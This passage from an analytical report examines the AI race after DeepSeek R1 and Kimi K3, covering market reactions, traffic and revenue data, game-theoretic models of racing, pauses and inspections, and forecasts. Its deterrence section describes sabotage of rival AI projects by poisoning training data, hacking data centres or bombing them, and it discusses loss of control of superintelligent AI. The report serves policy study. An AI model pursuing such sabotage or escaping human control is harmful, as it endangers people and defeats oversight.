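| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of AI. If a laboratory could train and run a strong reasoning model so cheaply, developers might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which would explain why chip companies lost the most. K3 gave investors no similar reason to expect lower costs. Running every test in Artificial Analysis's index cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5, but only $712 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also slower than all five models in Taboga's comparison.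 On this reading, investors learned in July that another company could supply a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices.

K3's release was worst for companies with a similar product and little else to sell. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop strong open models, but Tencent's shares fell only 1.3% and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%. Taboga attributes this to the companies' other businesses, through which they can make money from AI.

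Other events make it impossible to say how much of either fall the models caused. Both windows overlapped with earnings season. In July, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga does not treat the falls as upper limits on the models' effects either, because good news may have hidden part of those effects. Fortune (2026) reported that the July sell-off in chip shares had started before K3 came out. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% that Friday, even though it reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit.

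According to Fortune, investors instead feared that American companies could not keep their lead simply by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. That fear is closer to the worry of January 2025 than to Taboga's reading of K3. Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed when R1 came out, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt their share prices just as badly.

Economists usually try to remove the influence of the wider market by calculating an abnormal return:

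abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement.

If, for illustration, Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the S&P 500, the index's 1.5% fall would account for a 3% fall in Nvidia. That would leave an abnormal return of −14.0% after R1 and −1.6% after K3, an even sharper contrast than in Taboga's figures.

In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) applied a more elaborate version of this method to R1, using the period from 21 to 28 January. Generative AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Among companies outside the AI industry, those that had mentioned generative AI in earlier calls with investors gained about 1.2% relative to those that had not. This gain was worth roughly $200 billion across 733 companies, about a third of what Nvidia alone lost on 27 January. It was larger among companies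 that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which had the most to gain from a free model they could run on their own machines. Investors therefore seem to have expected R1 to move some of the profits from AI suppliers to companies that use AI.

### Did cheap models reduce the demand for chips?

Nvidia's later results contradict the fear behind the first sell-off. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before its shares fell sharply. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, almost three times as much. Annual revenue growth slowed from 114% in the year before the sell-off to 65% in the following year, when revenue reached $215.9 billion. Growth then picked up, and revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier. These figures don't cover Nvidia's competitors, and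 Insurance Journal (2026) noted growing optimism among investors about chips from Alphabet, Broadcom and AMD.

It is harder to say whether cheap models increased the demand. Taboga calls the outcome an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use a resource more efficiently and end up consuming more of it. This happens only if usage responds strongly enough to price. Suppose that usage is proportional to *p*^(−*η*), where *p* is the price of a token and *η* measures how strongly demand responds. Total spending is then proportional to

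*p* × *p*^(−*η*) = *p*^(1 − *η*).

If *η* is 1.5, halving the price multiplies usage by 2.8 and raises spending by 41%. If *η* is 0.06, usage rises by only 4% and spending falls by almost half. Demand for chips follows the same rule when the price falls because each token needs less computation.

The best available estimate is close to the lower value. It comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The study found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But it compared different models, and a cheap model may attract few users because it is worse. This kind of comparison can't show how usage changes when the whole market becomes cheaper.

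Usage also grew for reasons other than price. In OpenRouter's records, requests in which models call outside tools, as agents do, accounted for almost none of the tokens in early 2024 and about half by April 2026 (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*). Some of that demand would probably have come without cheap models, because models had become more capable. The evidence therefore refutes the prediction that chip demand would fall, but it doesn't establish that R1 made demand rise.

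### The leaders' share of traffic

Taboga also used OpenRouter's data to estimate how much traffic went to closed models from the leading American laboratories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four laboratories' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
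| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share hardly changed in the year after R1, then fell sharply within six months. K3 can't have caused much of the fall, because it came out only days before the last week measured. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese open models already made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June, and that DeepSeek, helped by its cheap V4 Flash, accounted for about 3 trillion tokens a day. The four laboratories' own volume still grew 39-fold over the 18 months, but they lost share because total traffic grew 109-fold.

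Sellers of closed models probably lost less of the revenue than of the traffic. Taboga cites research from mid-2025 that put the average price of a million tokens at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, sellers of closed models would collect about 71% of the revenue with 23% of the tokens, down from 93% when they had 64% of the tokens. These percentages are only a rough guide because prices have changed since 2025. But Sacra also found that OpenRouter, which charges a fee of about 5%, was earning roughly 60% less per token as its customers moved to cheaper models.

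Stock-market data also suggest that the use of closed models was worth more to investors than the use of open ones. Borri and colleagues ranked American companies by how closely their share prices had followed the growth of AI use over the previous 13 weeks. When they counted only the use of closed models, the top fifth of companies outperformed the bottom fifth by 0.52% a week. With open models, the difference was 0.23% and not statistically significant. These results cover only two years, from March 2024 to March 2026, when AI was spreading unusually fast.

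OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it had more than five million developers by December 2025, but Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. In May 2026 it was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion. OpenRouter's data leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, companies that buy directly from an AI lab, and people who run open models on their own hardware.

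OpenRouter is also designed to make switching models easy, and many of its customers are skilled developers, so the leaders' share has probably fallen less among ordinary businesses. The leaders' growth in volume on OpenRouter is unrepresentative too, because some of it came from developers who had already been using the same models elsewhere.

### What published weights do not include

Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, which is one limit on a follower's success. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours brought Moonshot's computing cluster close to its maximum. Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its chips for existing customers. It planned to admit new subscribers gradually, according to The Decoder's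 *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. The suspension came when interest in K3 was greatest, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for its developer's limited capacity. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings explains that other companies can then run the model on hardware they have already paid for. Chan expected hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. A model can reach far more users this way than its developer could serve alone, but the hosts collect much of the revenue.

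Besides a model and the capacity to serve it, customers need software that gives the model the right information and lets it use tools. A company that uses a coding agent such as Claude Code has usually connected it to its own programs and decided what the agent may change, and would have to repeat that work with a new supplier. Banks, hospitals and public agencies also want a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Using Moonshot's own service carries a further risk, since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. But trust can also favour open models, because a company that runs the weights itself doesn't have to send its data to anyone. This fits Zhao's finding that companies with secrets to protect gained more from R1.

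These advantages make customers slower to switch, but some still do. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Cursor, an American coding company, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026). CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that some businesses committed tens of millions of dollars for priority access to Moonshot's computing capacity. By June, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

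Being first may also bring in customers who stay. *State of AI* grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they started using a model. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher proportion than in later groups. According to the study, these users stayed because the models were the first to handle certain tasks well enough, and developers then built their systems around them. DeepSeek's models had no comparably loyal early group, although some users left and later came back. Early users may have been more committed to begin with, so the pattern is only suggestive.

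A simple calculation shows how much loyalty could matter. Suppose that a model sells for *T* months, that a follower matches it after *L* months, and that the leader then keeps a fraction *s* of its monthly profit. The leader's total, in months of full profit, is

*L* + *s*(*T* − *L*).

For a model that sells for a year, shortening the lag from six months to three cuts the leader's total profit by half if the leader earns nothing after the follower arrives. If the leader keeps half its monthly profit, the total falls by only a sixth, from 9 months of full profit to 7.5. Being first can therefore still be profitable when the lag is short, provided that enough customers stay.

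### Commercial and strategic advantage

Loyal customers can protect a company's profits after a rival has matched its model, but they don't protect its government if the rival's model is used against it in war or espionage. A laboratory could also gain the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner described from a system it used only internally. The traffic and revenue figures are of little help in assessing that possibility, because such a system would have no customers.

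Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that cheap Chinese models threaten the business plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on fees to recover the cost of data centres and larger models. If competition pushed those fees down far enough, the leaders could no longer afford the computing power that keeps them ahead. Nvidia's sales suggest that this had not happened by October 2026, at least for the industry as a whole, though some of the money spent on its chips came from investors rather than customers' fees.

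Serving customers also takes up chips that a lab could use for research. In July, Moonshot reserved capacity for subscribers, and it might otherwise have used some of that capacity to develop its next model.

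## Models of racing and what governments and laboratories did

A leading laboratory divides its chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5% to make them safer. A laboratory with a lead can shift more computing power to safety for a while without losing first place. For people who worry about the dangers of AI, this is the main argument for racing.

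Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the argument to democracies as a group. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. If Chinese laboratories stayed close behind instead, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives the same two reasons for extending the American lead: time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. These two uses of a lead conflict, since pausing to manage risks would shrink the lead and reduce the country's leverage.

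### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a leader's caution depends on its lead. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

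Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

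Suppose that full precautions would set a developer back two years. At maximum enmity, a leader who is two years ahead can still take all of them, but one who is seven months ahead chooses a safety level of 7/24, or 0.29, which leaves a 71% chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers that risk to 42%, as doubling the lead would.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. By this logic, R1's release could have reduced safety just by revealing how close DeepSeek was.

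In this model, how careful a laboratory is depends on its lead over its nearest rival. In December 2026 Anthropic's nearest rival was OpenAI, not a Chinese laboratory. A longer lead over China would therefore not make Anthropic or OpenAI more careful unless they agreed to use it for precautions or the government imposed the same precautions on both.

Some experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development was whether the opponent had just done so. Players' positions in the race also mattered, because unsafe development gave those who were behind a chance to catch up. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive about how companies and governments behave.

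### A follower that copies

The 2013 model has no imitation, but Gan's does. With *ν* for the leader's speed, *a* for the follower's own research and *δ* for the share of the gap copied each month, his steady gap converts into a lag in months:

lag = (1 − *a*/*ν*) / *δ*.

For example, a pure imitator that does no research of its own (*a* = 0) and copies one seventh of the gap each month trails by seven months, however fast the leader advances. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap in capability doubles, but the follower then has more to copy and also moves twice as fast. Blocking enough of the copying to lower *δ* to one twelfth lengthens the lag to 12 months.

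A more realistic follower might do its own research at 30% of the leader's speed and copy a tenth of the gap each month. It also settles seven months behind. If the leader doubles its speed, the lag grows to eight and a half months, and further increases in speed cannot push it beyond ten. To reach Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months, the leader would have to cut copying by 71%. Slowing the follower's own research, for example through chip controls, also helps, but even stopping it would add only three months. In this model, secrecy lengthens a lead far more than speed does. That is consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on distillation, but not with its greater emphasis on chips.

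The next table shows how long the leader could stop work on capabilities. It uses the second follower and changes only the rate of copying. The last column converts the remaining gap into months of the leader's normal progress.

| Lag before the pause | Share of the gap copied each month | Longest pause before the follower draws level | Lead left after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 3.4 months | None |
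| 7 months | 10% | 12.0 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 20.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 24 months | 2.9% | 41.3 months | 18.5 months |

A seven-month lead is thus enough for a six-month pause, and when the leader resumes, its lead grows back towards seven months. A two-year lead would allow a safety programme of more than three years. But these figures depend on how much the follower relies on copying. A government that overestimated this reliance could find out too late that its rival could continue alone.

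A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's scenario, it needs to spend only about 0.9% of its computing power on capabilities to keep up with the follower's own research and stay ahead. If it spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Gan also estimates how a pause might change the risk of catastrophe, which is 80% in the scenario if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer than that, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

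These results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because it can then stop dangerous projects elsewhere. If the follower instead continues and adds its own risk until it also reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe after the 24-month joint pause is 79%, almost as high as with no pause. The probabilities come from an invented scenario, but the comparison shows that the claim that a lead improves safety assumes the leader will make its rival's AI safe as well as its own.

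### If AI speeds up its own research

When AI helps to develop its successors, the leader's speed rises over time and the formula for a steady lag no longer holds. Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every six months on some scale and that the pure imitator still copies one seventh of the gap each month. The follower then settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's capability, and its lag is

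lag = ln(1 + *g*/*δ*) / *g*,

where *g* is the leader's monthly growth rate, here ln 2/6. The lag comes to 5.1 months, and the leader is 1.8 times as capable. If capability doubles every three months, the lag falls to 4.2 months, but the leader is 2.6 times as capable. Faster growth therefore brings the follower closer in time and leaves it further behind in capability.

A short lead could therefore be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Seven months would then bring almost six years of progress at the old rate. A leader could also keep its best models for internal use, so rivals would have none of those models' answers to distil.

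Anthropic expects a lead in chips to grow through the same process. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a national lead in chips helps only as far as a single project can use it. In its scenario, the United States has five times as much computing power as China but leads by only three to six months, because American companies divide their chips among many projects. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled 10% of the world's total in one project, that project could match OpenAI's computing power.

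### Monopoly, sabotage or cooperation

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, less than two months after R1. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, who had called the American position precarious in 2023. They rejected three existing strategies. They argued that leaving AI unrestricted would give terrorists dangerous capabilities. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the same capabilities and nobody could verify compliance. A government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would provoke an attack.

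They proposed deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). No great power would tolerate a rival close to an AI monopoly, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it. The threatened power could use spies to corrupt the rival's training data, hack the cooling systems of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Burying the data centres would not be a practical defence, since construction would take three to five times as long. Knowing this, each country would refrain from seeking dominance. A two-year lead might then be less safe than a seven-month one, because it would give the other side more reason to attack.

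In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising but doubt it could halt progress permanently. Deterrence also carries a risk of war. If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, making the standoff very unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

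A month before R1's release, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival has good reason to strike before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a great power could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could probably end democracy at home.

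Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump is also when developers are most likely to lose control. DeepSeek came close to o1 quickly, which fits the gradual case but is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did most of the research. Defenders of racing can reply that a rival may not act on the same reasoning, and that a country that refuses to race then has no protection if it is wrong.

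Abiri's argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* depends less on superintelligence. He says that giving up regulation to race makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if regulation slows developers down, and if being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He disputes all three, arguing for example that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.

Part of his evidence about lasting leads is weak. He uses percentage gaps on Arena and compares DeepSeek's $6 million with American costs of about $100 million, although he notes that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. He also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Aschenbrenner expected that it would, so they disagree largely about the value of a short lead.

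### Why rivals don't simply stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said publicly that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each of two firms earns more as its technology advances and less as its rival's advances, but progress also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

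If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from going on alone no longer justifies the risk. If the news arrives too slowly, neither dares to stop first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. Information about rivals therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms use it to confirm that a rival has stopped. It usually does harm in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams use it to decide how much safety to sacrifice in a single contest.

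A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If racing together raises each firm's profits by 4% a month, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, then firms that keep pace with safety research still gain 2% a month without any risk. Racing adds another 2%, so it is worse for both firms once its risk is equivalent to losing more than 2% a month. They may race even then, because each expects the other to.

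Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep new models hidden from rivals. A firm that uses an advance internally for months before its rival sees it, as some American laboratories have done, can build a larger lead before the rival responds.

Gan asks how closely inspectors would have to watch an agreement between two countries. In an example with invented payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing, so the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, where *p* is the chance of being caught in time. Cheating is worth less than restraint once *p* reaches 32%, even though a country that cheated at that level of inspection would still succeed about two times in three.

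Katzke and Futerman would dispute Gan's payoffs because they regard the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint even to a successful secret advance and races only because it expects the other to. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if only one country advances. Under his formula, if that chance were above 34%, a secret advance would be worth less than restraint, and his example would become a trust dilemma. Inspectors would then need only to reassure each side, not deter it. The choice between racing and cooperation here depends on how dangerous the technology is as well as on the size of the lead.

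An agreement may also weaken with time. If both countries keep adding chips during a pause, a follower that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Inspections good enough to deter cheating become too expensive after about 19 months, or after 32 if they cost half as much. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, with a five-year pause from 2035. On either estimate, inspections would become too expensive before that pause ended unless the two countries also restricted new chips or made monitoring much cheaper.

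### Policy in Washington and Beijing after R1

On 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release, President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February that too much regulation could kill the industry. In March, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The House of Representatives voted in May for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Trump's plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, again linked deregulation to staying ahead of China, according to Abiri.

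American companies already had far more money. Abiri cites private AI investment of $109 billion in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

Beijing's aims were somewhat different. Chan describes a policy, called AI Plus, of spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government. Open models suit this policy because a factory or hospital can adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier. China had supported open models before R1. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui called for AI to be available as open source. That July, regulators had also dropped a plan to require all generative AI services to be licensed before release, though they kept strict rules on content.

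Xi Jinping spoke of AI in competitive terms, telling the party leadership in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software. Chinese support for open models may not last. In May 2026, Anthropic thought that Chinese laboratories were beginning to keep their best models private, although Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that summer.

### Kimi K3 and the proposals to pace the frontier

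The US government responded to K3 with accusations of distillation and later with limits on renting chips abroad. On 28 July, 12 days after Moonshot announced K3, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies instead asked the government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They gave the prospect of automated AI research as their reason in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

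According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Amodei called in September for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic believes a meaningful slowdown requires several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. The think tank IFP recommended that Washington and Beijing use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

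In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token after its first phase of training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss had fallen to about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Under his proposal, laboratories would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well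 enough.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which was that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost". If so, a laboratory with close rivals stopped temporarily without a binding agreement.

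Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each laboratory measures the loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on the first phase of training would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. DeepSeek likewise built R1 on the same base model as V3, so a limit on perplexity would not have distinguished between them. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's essays had mentioned.

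An agreement among American laboratories to slow down would leave out their Chinese followers. If those followers mostly copy American work, they would slow down too, and the Americans could keep their lead for some time. The more research the Chinese laboratories do themselves, the sooner they would have to join for the agreement to last.

### Did DeepSeek cause the race?

Much of the language of racing predates R1. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, and the press reported that OpenAI had shown the White House plans for a data centre that could cost $100 billion. Sam Altman said on television on 4 December that the United States had to lead in AI. President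 Biden said much the same in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1.

Trump's order of 23 January came after R1's release but before the market panic of the 27th. It fitted his stated aim of removing the previous administration's rules, which he called onerous. R1 therefore did not start the race, but it could have sped it up. Nvidia's sales provide little evidence that it did, since their growth slowed in the year after the panic and picked up only later. But sales are an imperfect test, because Nvidia was growing from a much larger base and its chip production was limited. R1 may also have made existing plans easier to defend in Congress, which sales figures would not show.

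People also used R1 to support opposite policies. Amodei cited it as a reason to tighten chip controls, Brookings as evidence that the controls might backfire, and Abiri as a reason not to give up regulation for the sake of speed. Each had arguments that did not depend on DeepSeek, which suggests that R1 mostly served to justify positions people already held.

The size of the Chinese threat also doesn't easily explain Amodei's later change of position. In 2023, when Chinese models were well behind, he told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. By September 2026, K3 had brought China to within about five months of the frontier, and he was calling for a slower pace.

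## Which communities' predictions held up

People could cite R1 in support of so many policies partly because few had said beforehand exactly what they expected from Chinese laboratories. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested political experts' forecasts since the 1980s, describes a similar case in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. Before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's. Yet almost everyone felt vindicated afterwards, and conservatives said their pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

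### Rules for scoring

A forecast helps to decide between the lead-based and fast-follower accounts only if it meets three conditions. The forecaster made it before the outcome, it was specific enough to fail, and people on the other side gave the outcome a different probability. The size of that difference determines how much anyone should learn:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability one side gave the outcome / probability the other side gave it).

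In a hypothetical example, supporters of the lead-based account give a near-frontier Chinese model by early 2025 a 20% chance, and supporters of the fast-follower account give it 70%. Once the model appears, someone who thought the two accounts equally likely should favour the fast-follower account by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5 to 1. Someone who began at 10 to 1 for the lead-based account would still favour it by nearly 3 to 1. If both sides had said 60%, the ratio would be 1, and the model's appearance would not be evidence for either account.

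Faulty memory can remove most of the effect. If the lead-based side later recalls having said 50% instead of 20%, the ratio drops from 3.5 to 1.4, so only dated forecasts count.

Even a dated forecast can fail through bad luck. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses. One defeat can't show whether the general's judgement was poor, so researchers usually score many judgements together. If generals correctly put their chance of victory at 70% in each of ten battles, they will still win five or fewer about 15% of the time. The AI race offers even less evidence, because the eight Chinese releases from R1 to the updated V4 Pro relied on many of the same methods and suppliers, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

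### Scores for forecasts made before R1

The verdicts below are therefore in words. "Too vague" means no outcome would clearly have contradicted the forecast, and "untested" means the events that could decide it have not happened.

| Community | How durable is a lead? | What do chip controls achieve? | How easy is imitation? | Is racing worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and laboratory leaders | Too vague. Sullivan gave no size or date for the lead, and Amodei did not say how long a temporary one had to last. | Partly right. China still relies on foreign chips, but the 2022 rule left the H800 on sale. | No specific forecast. | Untested. Amodei's coalition of democracies does not exist. |
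| AI-safety strategists | Partly right. Aschenbrenner warned that China could match American models by mid-2026. It came close but did not draw level. | Right to doubt the controls, wrong about the reason. | Partly right. Copying was fast, but there is no public evidence that it depended on stolen secrets. | Untested, and the community was divided. |
| Compute-governance researchers | Mostly right. Big spenders reached new capabilities first, and others followed. | No dated forecast. | Partly right. Pilz and colleagues named several routes but not their speed. | Advice on using a lead, not a forecast. |
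| International relations and China scholars | Wrong. Toner and colleagues put the lag at years, not months. | Right that Chinese developers depended on Nvidia. | Too vague for AI. Gilli and Gilli wrote about weapons. | Untested. Washington did not adopt the regulation that Toner and colleagues thought it could afford. |
| Open-model advocates and DeepSeek | Divided. Liang was right that methods spread, but open models have not eclipsed closed ones in capability, as Sernau expected. | Partly right. Liang called chip bans DeepSeek's main problem, but the shortage did not stop V3 or R1. | Right that others could follow, wrong in Sernau's case about how. | No forecast. |
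| Investors | Right in one specific case, an open rival to o1. | No specific forecast. | Too vague. Share prices do not reveal an expected lag. | No forecast. |

Toner and colleagues made the clearest mistake, because their forecast met all three conditions. Their sources said in mid-2023 that Chinese models trailed by at least two or three years. GPT-4 was then three months old, and by Epoch AI's measurements a Chinese model overtook it in May 2024, 14 months after its release, so the estimate was too high even when it was made. DeepSeek, the company that would prove them wrong, was only a month old when their article appeared, according to Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), so they could hardly have judged it.

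The same article was right about chips. Toner and colleagues found that Chinese developers trained mostly on Nvidia hardware, and nearly all the leading ones still did in 2026. Aschenbrenner overestimated Chinese manufacturing when he thought China could make equivalent chips at two to three times the cost. He was right that chip controls would not keep China far behind, but its laboratories stayed close by using Nvidia chips bought earlier, rented abroad or possibly smuggled.

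R1 fit the predictions of both Pilz and colleagues and Sernau, since both expected followers to catch up with existing capabilities. They disagreed about who would reach new capabilities first, and on that question the record favours Pilz and colleagues. OpenAI produced the first reasoning model, and Anthropic led the move to agents. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds the same pattern in earlier research, where OpenAI and Google, both rich in computing power, developed modern language models and the formulas for scaling them up. Smaller teams have done better as followers. A group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

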